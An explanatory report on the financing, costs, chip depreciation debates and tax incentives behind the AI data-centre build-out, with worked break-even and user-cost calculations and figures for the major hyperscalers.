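# The AI data-centre build-out: debt, overcapacity and how a correction could unfold

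## What is being built, by whom, and what a capacity bubble is

An AI data centre is an industrial building, or a campus of several, full of specialised chips used to train and run artificial-intelligence models. A small group of American technology companies is paying for most of the new ones. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of their spending, puts the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion for July to September 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. Capital expenditure is money spent on assets that last more than a year, and most of what these firms spend now goes on data centres and the equipment inside them. Until recently they could pay for it out of their own income. Since 2025 they have borrowed a growing share of the money, so lenders as well as shareholders now have a stake in whether they are building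 too much.

### The building and its contents

A project starts with land and a power connection, and the power is usually harder to get. A utility has to agree to serve the site and may first have to build a substation or transmission line, which can take years. Some builders generate electricity on site instead. Oracle, the database company that has become a large cloud provider, plans to run a site in New Mexico on fuel cells and is arranging grid power for another in Wisconsin, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report on Oracle's September 2026 earnings call.

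The building is a plain shell filled with electrical and mechanical equipment, such as transformers, backup batteries and generators, pumps, and chillers. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and AI chips sit so close together that air alone often cannot cool them, so many new sites pump liquid past them. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Switches and optical cables link tens of thousands of them so they can work together on one model.

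The industry measures a data centre's size in megawatts rather than floor area because power limits how many chips a site can run. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Companies' figures may not be comparable, since one may count only the power that reaches the computers and another the whole site, including cooling. According to 龙, Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of capacity and more than 300,000 GPUs to customers in the three months to August 2026. That is a little under 3 kilowatts per GPU, roughly what a domestic oven draws, including each chip's share of the power used by other equipment. About 131,000 of those GPUs went to one campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle has delivered six of eight planned buildings and OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model. S&P Global (2025) describes Abilene as a gigawatt-scale project of Stargate, an initiative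 by Oracle, OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Microsoft added about a gigawatt of capacity in one quarter of 2026, according to the property-data firm CoStar.

Chips lose their value much faster than buildings. Alphabet told investors in October that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure had gone on servers and networking equipment, with useful lives of six years, and 35% on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. (Useful life is the period over which a company spreads an asset's cost in its accounts.) Microsoft spent an even larger share on short-lived assets, about three quarters according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), and most of that went on processors. Most of the money therefore goes on the assets that lose their value soonest. An empty hall can wait a few years for a tenant, but chips bought too early lose much of their value in that time.

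### Who pays whom

The money comes from end customers, such as a person with a chatbot subscription or a software firm whose programmers use a coding model all day. Some pay an AI lab, a company that trains and sells models. Others pay a cloud company that resells the labs' models alongside its own, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service.

The best-known labs are OpenAI and Anthropic, and they rent much of their computing. The size of their commitments became clearer in October 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the company has committed at least $389.9 billion to its computing suppliers. At least $110 billion of that is due to Amazon by April 2036 on take-or-pay terms, which means Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

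The next group of companies owns the chips and rents them out. The largest are the hyperscalers, which in this report are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, though official reports differ on which companies they count. Meta fits the description least well because it builds largely for its own products. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are younger companies that also rent out chips, usually with more debt for their size and fewer other sources of income.

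Hyperscalers can lease data centres from developers instead of owning them. Oracle long relied on rented space to expand without spending as heavily as its rivals, S&P Global notes. Mixed arrangements are also common. Meta holds 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will pay rent on both once they open, Fitzgerald writes. Relying on outside suppliers can mean delays. Microsoft spent less than analysts expected last quarter, partly because outside suppliers of capacity were running late, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*.

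Chip makers receive a large share of the spending. S&P Global (2026) describes Nvidia and AMD as dominant, and the big cloud companies' own chips as a partial alternative. A chip maker is normally paid around delivery, years before the chips have earned back their price, so it carries little of the long-term risk unless it has also funded or guaranteed the buyer. Utilities, by contrast, build power lines and plants that last for decades and recover the cost slowly through electricity bills, so they or their other customers could be left with the unrecovered cost if a data centre closes early.

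Lenders put money in near the start and wait longest to get it back. They include banks, funds that lend to developers, and investors in the hyperscalers' own bonds. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises a November report by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, on who holds that debt. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending vehicles hold the riskier slices of developers' debt. The largest US bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the whole chain, from technology firms to utilities.

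Some suppliers also fund their customers. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon many times that amount for computing. In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, which then spends the money with that supplier or its partners. Anthropic has plenty of paying customers, so its payments to Amazon don't come only from Amazon's investment. But revenue from circular financing gives outsiders weaker evidence of demand than revenue from end customers.

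This report uses several finance terms. Equity is ownership of a company, and its holders get whatever remains after everyone else has been paid. A bond is a debt that the borrower divides into pieces and sells to many investors, who can trade them. A loan is a debt under a contract with one lender or a small group. A credit rating is an agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to repay, and a borrower with a poor grade pays more interest. Collateral is property that a lender may seize if the borrower stops paying; for data centres it can be the building, the chips or the rent from a lease. Large companies mix these sources. Alphabet, for example, recently sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a type of bond (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

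### The scale in late 2026

The table gives the latest quarter and the current annual plan for the five largest spenders. The figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta come from Fitzgerald, and those for Microsoft from Herrera. Oracle's quarterly figure comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026), and its annual plan from Holloway's *Oracle Q1 Results* (2026).

| Company | Capital expenditure, latest quarter | Annual plan |
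| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion (2026) |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion (2026) |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion (2026) |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion (2026) |
| Oracle | $28.5 billion (June to August) | $90–95 billion (year to May 2027) |

The quarterly column adds up to about $239 billion, though Oracle's quarter ends a month before the others'. Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), and its capital spending has long included warehouses. But Amazon attributes the increase from $128 billion in 2025 mainly to AI.

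Guidance for 2027 is mostly qualitative so far. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion for the big four (the table without Oracle) is likely. Analysts' forecasts are of similar size. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites S&P Global figures for technology infrastructure of $404 billion in 2025, $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. These forecasts are weak evidence of future demand because analysts base them largely on the companies' stated spending plans.

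The growth is recent. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the big four spent about $250 billion in all of 2024, not much more than they now spend in a quarter. In the third quarter of 2025 Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent $78 billion, 89% more than a year earlier, and Bloomberg's *Meta, Microsoft Test Investors With AI-Fueled Spending Surge* (2025) described investors as nervous about the cost. By February 2026 the big four planned to spend more than $630 billion that year, according to Fortune (2026). By July the planned total had passed $720 billion.

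Income grew over the same period, but not as fast. Amazon (2026) reports that its operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash in the twelve months to September 2026, but its free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, was negative $42.4 billion. A firm with negative free cash flow must borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. The big four's combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Borrowing filled much of the gap. Lichtenberg reports that by October, debt issues tied to advanced computing had reached about five times their total for all of 2023.

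### Four things that "bubble" can mean

People often mean different things by an "AI bubble". A share price can be too high, companies can build too much, the financing can be fragile, or supply can run ahead of demand for a year or two. These problems often occur together, but any one of them can occur without the others.

Shares are overpriced when they cost more than the company's future profits can justify. On 29 October 2026 Amazon reported the fastest growth in its cloud business for nearly five years, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that customers were "gobbling up" new capacity. The shares still fell by 5% to 7% that evening, because investors disliked the cash outflow and weak results elsewhere in the company. The fall does not prove that the shares had been overpriced. But even if they had been, and the price halved, the data centres would be just as full the next day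 and Amazon would have the same cash coming in to pay its debts.

The most important kind of bubble here is a capacity bubble, which means building so much that realistic future revenue cannot cover the cost of the capacity, including a normal return. A company could do this without being in financial trouble. According to Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Microsoft is the only major hyperscaler that has not issued debt in 2026, and it expects positive free cash flow through its 2027 fiscal year. If it had bought far too many chips, it could write off many of them and still pay every creditor on time. If investors had foreseen the mistake and already marked down the shares, the shares would not have been overpriced either. Brill has an interest in the subject because he manages bond portfolios at Invesco that may hold hyperscalers' debt, but he also distinguishes overbuilding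 from an inability to repay debt. He sees the central credit risk as investment getting ahead of demand, whether or not the hyperscalers can meet their obligations.

Financing is fragile when a modest shock, such as a rise in interest rates or a late tenant, would leave borrowers unable to pay or renew their debts. Oracle's lenders could take fright even though the company reported that 97.9% of its GPUs were in use in the summer of 2026. 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026) reports that Oracle also had $125 billion of debt, negative free cash flow, and less cash and a lower credit rating than its large rivals. Its shares had dropped by about 22% over the year while the wider market rose. Brill mentions that Oracle's credit spread, the extra interest a borrower pays above a government bond of the same length, has widened. None of this means that Oracle is about to default.

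A temporary glut can occur even when the long-run forecast is right, the borrower is sound and the shares are fairly priced, because data centre capacity is delivered in large batches. Oracle delivered nearly three times as much capacity in one quarter as in the quarter before. If customers needed nine months to move in, much of the equipment would stand idle in the meantime. How long a glut can last and still count as temporary depends on the asset. A chip with a useful life of six years loses a sixth of its accounting life if it sits idle for one year, and by then a better chip may be on sale. An idle year can therefore be a permanent loss for the owner of the chips but only an inconvenience for the owner of a building that lasts 30 years.

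### The test for a capacity bubble

The test in this report is whether realistic revenue covers the full cost of the capacity. That cost includes the chips, the building, the power and the upkeep, plus a normal return for whoever supplied the money. An owner who spends $100 on chips needs $16.67 a year after running costs to recover the money over six years, and about $23 a year to earn a 10% annual return as well. A company that clears $18 a year gets its money back and may never miss a debt payment, but its return is too low to have justified the investment.

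"Realistic" is the harder word to apply. Signed contracts help, and there are many of them. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results report $677 billion of contracted commercial revenue not yet booked at the end of September. But a contract with an AI lab is only as reliable as the lab's ability to pay, which depends on what end customers spend and how long investors will cover any shortfall. So the test has to trace revenue back to the end customers.

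It also has to use the original cost. A new owner who buys a bankrupt data centre for 30 cents on the dollar may run it at a good profit for years, but the people who paid for its construction still overbuilt.

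## What a data centre costs and what it must earn

Whether realistic revenue can cover the cost of AI capacity depends on how high that cost is and how many years the capacity earns revenue. Estimates for one gigawatt range from $35 billion to $60 billion, and differ mainly in the cost of the chips. How long the chips will earn revenue is harder to estimate and matters more. On the figures below, a data centre whose chips earn for three years needs over 50% more revenue a year to cover its costs than one whose chips earn for six.

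### The cost of one gigawatt

In June 2026 Young Liu, chairman of Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles AI servers, said a one-gigawatt data centre would cost up to $47 billion. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, that figure is for a data centre using Vera Rubin chips, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. It would hold up to 3,557 racks, the cabinets that house the servers, at about $9.1 million each. The racks would cost about $32.4 billion in total, leaving about $14.6 billion for the building, power, cooling and anything else.

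Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the rest pays for mechanical and electrical equipment, the building shell, construction labour and land. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion in autumn 2025. Bernstein priced a rack of GB200s, a Blackwell model, at $5.9 million, so $35 billion buys about 5,900 racks. The rack price includes $3.4 million for compute hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure.

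| Estimate | Basis | Computing hardware | Everything else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foxconn | Vera Rubin racks | $32 billion | $15 billion | $47 billion |
| Epoch AI | typical large site | $30 billion | $14 billion | $44 billion |
| Bernstein | GB200 racks | $20 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion |

The splits for Foxconn and Bernstein are calculated from their figures per rack, and the categories may not match exactly (some networking could be counted in either one). But the three estimates roughly agree on everything except the computing hardware. A Vera Rubin rack costs more than twice as much as a GB200 rack and draws more power, so fewer fit into a gigawatt. It also does far more computing, so a gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks may still be better value despite costing more.

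The estimates may also define a gigawatt differently, since Epoch AI counts only the power that reaches the servers. In Epoch AI's separate model of annual costs, cooling and other overheads add 14% to server power, so $44 billion per gigawatt of server power is roughly $39 billion per gigawatt drawn by the whole site. The model assumes that all the power comes from the grid, and a builder who has to install generators or fuel cells would pay more.

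Nvidia put the cost at $50–60 billion per gigawatt on a 2025 earnings call. Bernstein thought Nvidia had future chips in mind. Nvidia and Foxconn also sell the hardware, and a high figure encourages investors to expect more sales.

Computing hardware makes up 58% to 69% of the total in the table, in line with the 65% of its spending that Alphabet reported for servers and networking.

### From a cost to a yearly bill

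The capital recovery formula turns a one-off cost into equal annual payments. Banks use the same formula for a fixed-rate mortgage:

annual payment = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the return that the lenders and investors require, and n is the number of years the asset can earn income. The payments cover the original cost plus a return of r each year on the part not yet repaid.

With an assumed required return of 8% and a chip life of five years, the formula gives 0.08 / (1 − 0.681), or about 0.25, so every $100 of chips must earn about $25 a year. (Epoch AI uses a similar factor, 0.24, for servers.) On Foxconn's figures, the racks cost $32.4 billion and must therefore earn about $8.1 billion a year.

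The building and its equipment last longer than the chips. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.13 for the facility, which at 8% corresponds to a life of about 12 years. On $14.6 billion, that is $1.9 billion a year. A 20-year life would reduce it to $1.5 billion, so the assumed lifespan matters much less here than it does for the chips.

Electricity costs less than either. A data centre drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 8.34 cents each, Epoch AI's average for the states where developers are building data centres, that costs about $0.7 billion. Foxconn estimates $1.3 billion, which implies a price of almost 15 cents. Even at Foxconn's estimate, the chips cost six times as much as the power.

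The total for five-year chips is $10.7 billion a year. At these costs, Microsoft would need roughly that much extra revenue every year to pay for the capacity it added in one quarter of 2026, which was about a gigawatt.

Dividing the yearly bill by chip-hours makes it easier to compare with what customers pay. If each rack holds 72 GPUs, as in Nvidia's NVL72 design, the site has about 256,000 GPUs, which can run for a combined 2.24 billion hours a year. The table shows the cost per paid chip-hour, first with every chip in paid use and then with half of them idle.

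| Chip life | Chips, per year | Total, per year | Break-even price per chip-hour | With half unused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | $12.6 billion | $15.2 billion | $6.80 | $13.20 |
| 4 years | $9.8 billion | $12.4 billion | $5.50 | $10.70 |
| 5 years | $8.1 billion | $10.7 billion | $4.80 | $9.20 |
| 6 years | $7.0 billion | $9.6 billion | $4.30 | $8.30 |

These prices leave out repairs, staff, property tax and the owner's software and sales costs, so the real break-even is somewhat higher. They also apply only to this generation of chip. An older GPU cost less and can break even at a lower rent. (A later section compares break-even prices with the rents that owners actually get.)

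Idle capacity raises the break-even price the most. An owner with half the chips unused saves about half the electricity and almost nothing else, so the break-even price nearly doubles. Chip life has the next-largest effect. Raising the required return from 8% to 10% adds less than $1 billion a year. Epoch AI's model shows the same sensitivity to chip life. Its typical site costs $8.5 billion a year, but this rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Its totals are lower than those in the table partly because it uses prices for the older GB200 racks.

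The break-even prices are also based on a constant rent over the chip's life, but a chip's rent usually falls as better ones arrive. If it fell by 20% a year over a five-year life, the owner would have to charge about $6.90 an hour in the first year to recover the same costs, and would get only $2.80 in the fifth. A chip that rented for $5 an hour when new would then lose money, even though $5 is above the break-even price in the table.

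### When a chip stops being useful

A chip can break, become uncompetitive, or reach the end of its depreciation schedule. These events may happen years apart, and much of the disagreement about how long chips last comes from treating them as the same event.

GPUs rarely break. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) disputes the widely repeated failure rate of 9% a year. That figure comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, where faulty GPUs and their memory caused 220 of 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days. But Meta counted interruptions rather than replacements, and a restart fixes most memory errors. Staff at Delta, an academic computing cluster, replaced 0.36% of its A100s a year and 0.82% of its newer H100s. These rates are rough because they rest on only six replacements, about two of them H100s. Even so, the true rates would have to be at least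 ten times higher for breakage to justify a three-year life.

Zeoli also points out that Google's cloud retired its last P100s nine years after that chip's launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. These dates show that chips that still work can be of some use for a long time. They are weaker evidence of how long a typical chip was used, because a chip bought three years after launch and retired nine years after launch was in use for only six. They also don't show what the chips earned towards the end.

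A chip becomes technically obsolete when newer ones do the same work so much more cheaply that customers will no longer pay enough for it. The owner may still keep it running. In the example above, electricity costs about 33 cents per chip-hour, so an owner who has already paid for the chip gains by renting it out at $1 an hour, even though the investment needed $4.80. A data centre can therefore be full at rents too low to justify the investment.

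Scarce power can lead owners to retire chips sooner. If a site has no spare megawatts, an old chip takes up electricity that a newer one could use to do more work. But the owner often can't simply swap them, because an older hall may need new power and cooling before it can take the new racks. Foxconn's and Bernstein's figures imply roughly 280 kilowatts per Vera Rubin rack, compared with 170 per GB200 rack, including other equipment on the site.

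A server's accounting life is management's forecast of how long it will be used. A company that buys $1 billion of servers and expects to use them for six years records $167 million a year in depreciation expense. Over five years the annual expense would be $200 million, and over three years $333 million (Sean, 2026, *GPU Depreciation Explained*). The choice changes reported profit but not cash, because the company pays the same for the servers and tax law sets its own depreciation schedules. Depreciation also excludes the return on the money invested, so a company can report a profit on its chips while earning less than the capital recovery formula requires.

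### What the companies assume

Between 2022 and 2025 all the large cloud companies lengthened the lives they assume for servers, and only Amazon has partly reversed the change. The current figures in the table, except Oracle's, come from Sean's review of annual reports. The history comes mainly from *The Useful Life Question*, by the activist investor Parker, and from filings collected in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Bloomberg's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025) reports Oracle's move to five years. Parker, relying on press summaries, gives Oracle's current figure as six years.

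| Company | Current server life | Changes | Effect the company disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | 4 to 5 years (2022); 5 to 6 (2024); back to 5 for a subset (2025) | Depreciation $3.6 billion lower in 2022, $3.2 billion lower in 2024, $1.4 billion higher in 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | 4 to 6 years (July 2022) | Operating income about $3.7 billion higher in fiscal 2023 (forecast) |
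| Alphabet | generally 6 years | 4 to 6 years (2023) | Depreciation $3.9 billion lower in 2023 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | 5 to 5.5 years for most servers (2025) | Depreciation $2.9 billion lower in 2025 |
| Oracle | 6 years | 4 to 5 years (2023), then a further review in fiscal 2025 | |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | 5 to 6 years (2023) | Expenses $20 million lower in 2023 |

None of these companies reports GPUs separately, as Sean notes. They give one useful life, or a range, for servers and networking equipment, including AI chips. Microsoft's range of two to six years is consistent with almost any view of how long a GPU lasts.

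A change in the estimated life of equipment has its largest effect immediately, because the company applies it to old equipment as well as new and does not restate earlier years. A $100 server that is three years into a four-year depreciation schedule has $25 left to depreciate, normally all in the fourth year. Extending its life to six years spreads that $25 over three years and reduces the next annual charge from $25 to about $8. For a new $100 server, the same extension reduces the annual charge only from $25 to about $17.

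### The charge that profits are overstated

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits in this way. He called it "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", according to The Wealth Advisor's *‘Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Accuses AI Hyperscalers Of Artificially Boosting Earnings*. Burry argued that Nvidia brings out new products every two to three years, so heavy buying of its chips should not have led the companies to assume longer useful lives for them. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, overstating Oracle's profits by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8% in 2028. IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Reveals 'Sinister' Accounting Tricks of Mag 7 Firms* gives a higher figure for Oracle, up to 62% through 2028. Burry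 had money at stake. Roytburg (2025), in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*, describes his large bet on a fall in prices.

The understatement Burry alleged averages $59 billion a year across five companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta recorded $41.6 billion of depreciation in the first quarter of 2026, or $166 billion at an annual rate, according to CTech's *The AI spending surge has a catch*. Burry was in effect saying that the true expense is roughly a third higher.

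Nvidia replied that its customers use lives of four to six years because that is how long they see the chips being used, as National Law Review recounts. The case for the longer lives is that a chip moves down a ladder of jobs. It might spend its first years training the most advanced models, then run finished models for customers, and end up on lighter work that can tolerate a slower machine. In November 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, added that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer, according to Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*

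Burry's argument is weakest where it infers how long customers will use a chip from how often Nvidia releases a new one. Nvidia releases a new chip every two or three years, but the old one can keep earning long after a better one goes on sale. The dates don't fit a scheme to hide AI costs very well either. Microsoft and Alphabet made their big extensions to assumed server lives in 2022 and early 2023, when ordinary cloud servers still made up most of their fleets. Amazon had already shortened some lives ten months before Burry wrote that all the hyperscalers were lengthening them. But the early dates also weaken the companies' defence, because experience with ordinary servers is poor evidence of how long an AI chip will last.

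Critics often point to January 2025, when Amazon shortened the estimated useful lives of some equipment and Meta lengthened them for most of its own. Amazon cited the faster pace of technological development, particularly in AI. Parker concludes that when two companies with similar hardware change their estimates in opposite directions, the difference in their profits reflects how elastic the estimates are. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, disagrees because accounting rules base an asset's useful life on how long the particular company expects to use it, and two companies may plan to replace the same server at different times. A company that plans to sell after three years should also deduct the expected resale price from the cost it depreciates, which narrows the gap in annual expense.

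The contrast is also smaller than it looks. Amazon cut the useful life of part of its fleet from six years to five, while Meta raised its figure from five to five and a half, so the two ended up closer together than they had started. The newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet found it odd that Meta gained $2.9 billion from a half-year change when a full-year change cost the much larger Amazon only about $1 billion. Part of the reason must be that Amazon changed the useful life of only some of its equipment.

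Cooper thinks companies may well be recording too little expense on AI infrastructure in its early years, even where management has estimated the useful lives honestly. US rules, unlike international ones, do not require a company to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately. Suppose $80 of a $100 system wears out in four years and the other $20 lasts ten. Depreciating the two parts separately would give an expense of $22 a year for the first four years, while a single six-year schedule would give less than $17.

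Zeoli reaches a similar conclusion by looking at revenue. A GPU earns most of its money early, but the usual depreciation method spreads its cost evenly. If rents fall by 20% a year, a chip with a six-year life earns about two-thirds of its total revenue in the first three years, while its owner records only half its cost as an expense. A young fleet therefore looks more profitable than it will prove to be over its life, and almost all AI fleets are young. This criticism seems sounder than Burry's because it holds even if every chip lasts as long as its owner expects.

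Much of the depreciation is also still to come. The four companies' capital expenditure in the first quarter of 2026 was $133 billion, more than three times their depreciation, according to CTech. A company starts depreciating a data centre only when it is ready for use. At the end of 2025 Amazon had $71.7 billion of construction in progress, up from $46.6 billion a year before, according to the extract from its annual report at edgar.tools (2026). CTech cites forecasts that the four companies' depreciation will exceed $430 billion a year within five years. Their current profits are therefore weak evidence that the investment is paying off, whichever useful life is right.

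### Write-downs and policy changes so far

If the chips were already earning much less than planned, we might expect their owners to take write-downs, cutting the chips' recorded value and taking the loss at once. Among the large companies, Amazon has come closest to doing this. In the last quarter of 2024 it decided to retire some equipment early and took about $920 million in accelerated depreciation and related charges. Cooper treats this as a sign that the system corrects itself, since managers who assume too long a life for their equipment eventually have to explain the loss.

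But the correction can come very late. Rajgopal explains that under US rules, a company writes equipment down only if the total cash it expects from using and selling the equipment is less than its recorded value. The test ignores the time value of money. The owner in the earlier example, who clears $18 a year on $100 of chips, expects $108 over six years, so there is no write-down despite the poor return. The test also usually applies to a whole group of assets, so profitable equipment can prevent a write-down of the rest. Resale prices for AI chips offer an outside check on recorded values, and lenders who take chips as security depend on them, but few used chips are traded and their prices swing with shortages.

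Few companies have changed their depreciation policies in 2026, and those that have mostly assume longer lives for their equipment. Sean found no change in Microsoft's report for the year to June 2026. Meta has extended the assumed life of some servers to seven years, according to CTech, but these are not AI servers, and a shortage of memory chips has made replacements hard to get. Hudson Labs lists smaller companies that have recently gone from five years to six, including the cloud firms DigitalOcean and Fastly. Amazon, which has more experience of renting out computers than any rival, remains the only large company to have shortened its estimate because of AI.

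## How tax incentives change the decision to build

Tax law sets the schedule for deducting the cost of a chip, regardless of the useful life the owner assumes in its accounts. Since July 2025, federal law has let a company deduct the whole cost of a server in the year it starts using it. Most states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and some cities and counties reduce property tax. On the assumptions below, the federal and state breaks together lower the yearly cost of AI chips by about 9%. That can decide which of two states gets a project, but it matters much less than whether the chips are in use.

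### The federal write-off

The federal government taxes corporate profit at 21% after deductions. Under the ordinary rules, a company deducts a server's cost on a five-year schedule, with 20% in the first year, 32% in the second and smaller shares after that. Public Law 119-21, the tax law of July 2025, lets it deduct 100% in the first year and sets no end date. An earlier law allowed the same through 2022, but the immediately deductible share then fell by 20 percentage points a year and would have reached zero in 2027.

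Equipment qualifies if its ordinary tax life is 20 years or less. That includes chips, servers, networking gear and much of the power and cooling equipment. The building shell doesn't qualify, and its owner deducts the cost over 39 years.

The write-off changes when a company pays tax, but not the total. Deducting the $32.4 billion cost of the racks in Foxconn's one-gigawatt data centre saves $6.8 billion of tax either way. With the write-off, the owner saves all of it in the first year, compared with about $1.4 billion under the ordinary rules. The extra $5.4 billion that year is like an interest-free loan from the government, which the owner repays through higher taxes later. Only a company with enough taxable profit can use the whole deduction straight away, so the write-off is worth more to Microsoft than to a neocloud that is losing money.

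### State and local tax breaks

By 2024, 34 states exempted data centres from sales tax and four more had no sales tax, according to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), an audit for the Virginia legislature. Northern Virginia is the world's largest data-centre market, and the state's exemption is among the best documented. To qualify, a company normally has to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. The company and its tenants pay no sales tax on servers, networking gear, cooling equipment or backup generators, but building work remains taxable.

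Virginia's exemption runs to 2035. Indiana allows benefits for up to 50 years and Wisconsin sets no limit, according to the American Economic Liberties Project (2025), an anti-monopoly group. Signal Ohio reports that Ohio has promised affiliates of Google, Meta and Amazon about $600 million each over 40 years, and that the last of the deals ends in 2058.

Local governments can also reduce their taxes on buildings and equipment. JLARC calculated how much different Virginia counties would collect over five years from a data centre with $150 million of computer equipment. The totals ranged from $0.4 million to $10.8 million, because some counties had cut their rates to attract the industry. Oregon's property tax abatements saved Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta a total of $616 million from 2016 to 2025, according to Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, in a release that AutoInformed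 republished.

### What the breaks are worth to a builder

Economists measure the effect of taxes on investment with the user cost of capital, which is what an asset has to earn in a year to be worth owning:

cost of using capital = q(r + δ)(1 − τz)/(1 − τ)

Here q is the price of the asset, including any sales tax, r is the return investors require, and δ is the share of its value the asset loses in a year. The corporate tax rate is τ. The last term, z, is the present value of the tax deductions for each dollar spent, and it is below 1 when the owner has to wait for some of them. Dividing by 1 − τ accounts for the tax on the asset's earnings.

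Suppose chips lose 20% of their value a year and investors require 8%. With no taxes, $100 of chips would have to earn $28 in the first year. This is more than the level payment of about $25 from the capital recovery formula because the user cost starts higher and falls as the chips lose value. At an 8% discount rate, the ordinary five-year schedule gives a z of about 0.876, counting the first year's deduction at full value. The tax part of the formula is (1 − 0.21 × 0.876)/(1 − 0.21), or 1.033, so corporate tax adds 3.3% to the user cost. With an immediate write-off, z is 1, so the numerator and denominator are equal and corporate tax adds nothing. A 6% sales tax raises q from $100 to $106.

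| Tax treatment | First-year cost per $100 of chips | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five-year deductions, 6% sales tax | $30.66 | |
| Immediate write-off, 6% sales tax | $29.68 | −3.2% |
| Five-year deductions, no sales tax | $28.92 | −5.7% |
| Immediate write-off, no sales tax | $28.00 | −8.7% |

The percentages don't depend on how fast the chips lose value. The state exemption is worth more than the federal write-off because it removes a tax, while the write-off only postpones one.

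Neither is large compared with the other risks of the business. A 6% sales tax on Foxconn's racks would add about $0.5 billion a year to the owner's costs. That would raise the break-even price of $4.80 per chip-hour by 22 cents, while leaving half the chips idle would raise it by $4.40.

The formula leaves out how the owner pays for the chips. A company that borrows can deduct its interest, up to a limit, even after deducting the full price of the equipment. The tax system then subsidises the purchase and favours debt over other ways of raising the money.

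### Why each new set of chips renews the loss

Virginia's sales tax exemption covers replacement equipment as well as the original purchase. The state would give up the tax only once in 20 years on a machine that lasted that long, but AI chips need replacing much sooner. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) assumes that operators replace their equipment every five years. At 6%, the tax on Foxconn's racks would be $1.9 billion. Over 20 years, a building would need four sets, and the state and its localities would forgo $7.8 billion if each set cost the same.

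Replacement equipment can account for most of the cost of a tax exemption. Washington State ended its exemption for replacement servers in 2026, which the governor's office expected to raise $60 million a year. The governor now proposes ending the last exemption for new data centres, which would raise a little over $25 million a year, according to *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026).

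The losses have grown far beyond what states expected. In the table, the Texas and Georgia projections come from Good Jobs First, the earlier Texas forecast from AJC (2026), and the Ohio figures from Fortune (2026).

| State | Latest annual loss | Earlier figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Georgia | $2.5 billion (fiscal 2026, projected) | about $0.3 billion (previous projection for the same year) |
| Virginia | $1.9 billion (fiscal 2025) | $0.9 billion (fiscal 2023) |
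| Ohio | nearly $1.6 billion (2025) | $0.14 billion (forecast for fiscal 2025) |
| Texas | $1.3 billion (fiscal 2026, projected) | $0.13 billion (2023 forecast for 2025) |

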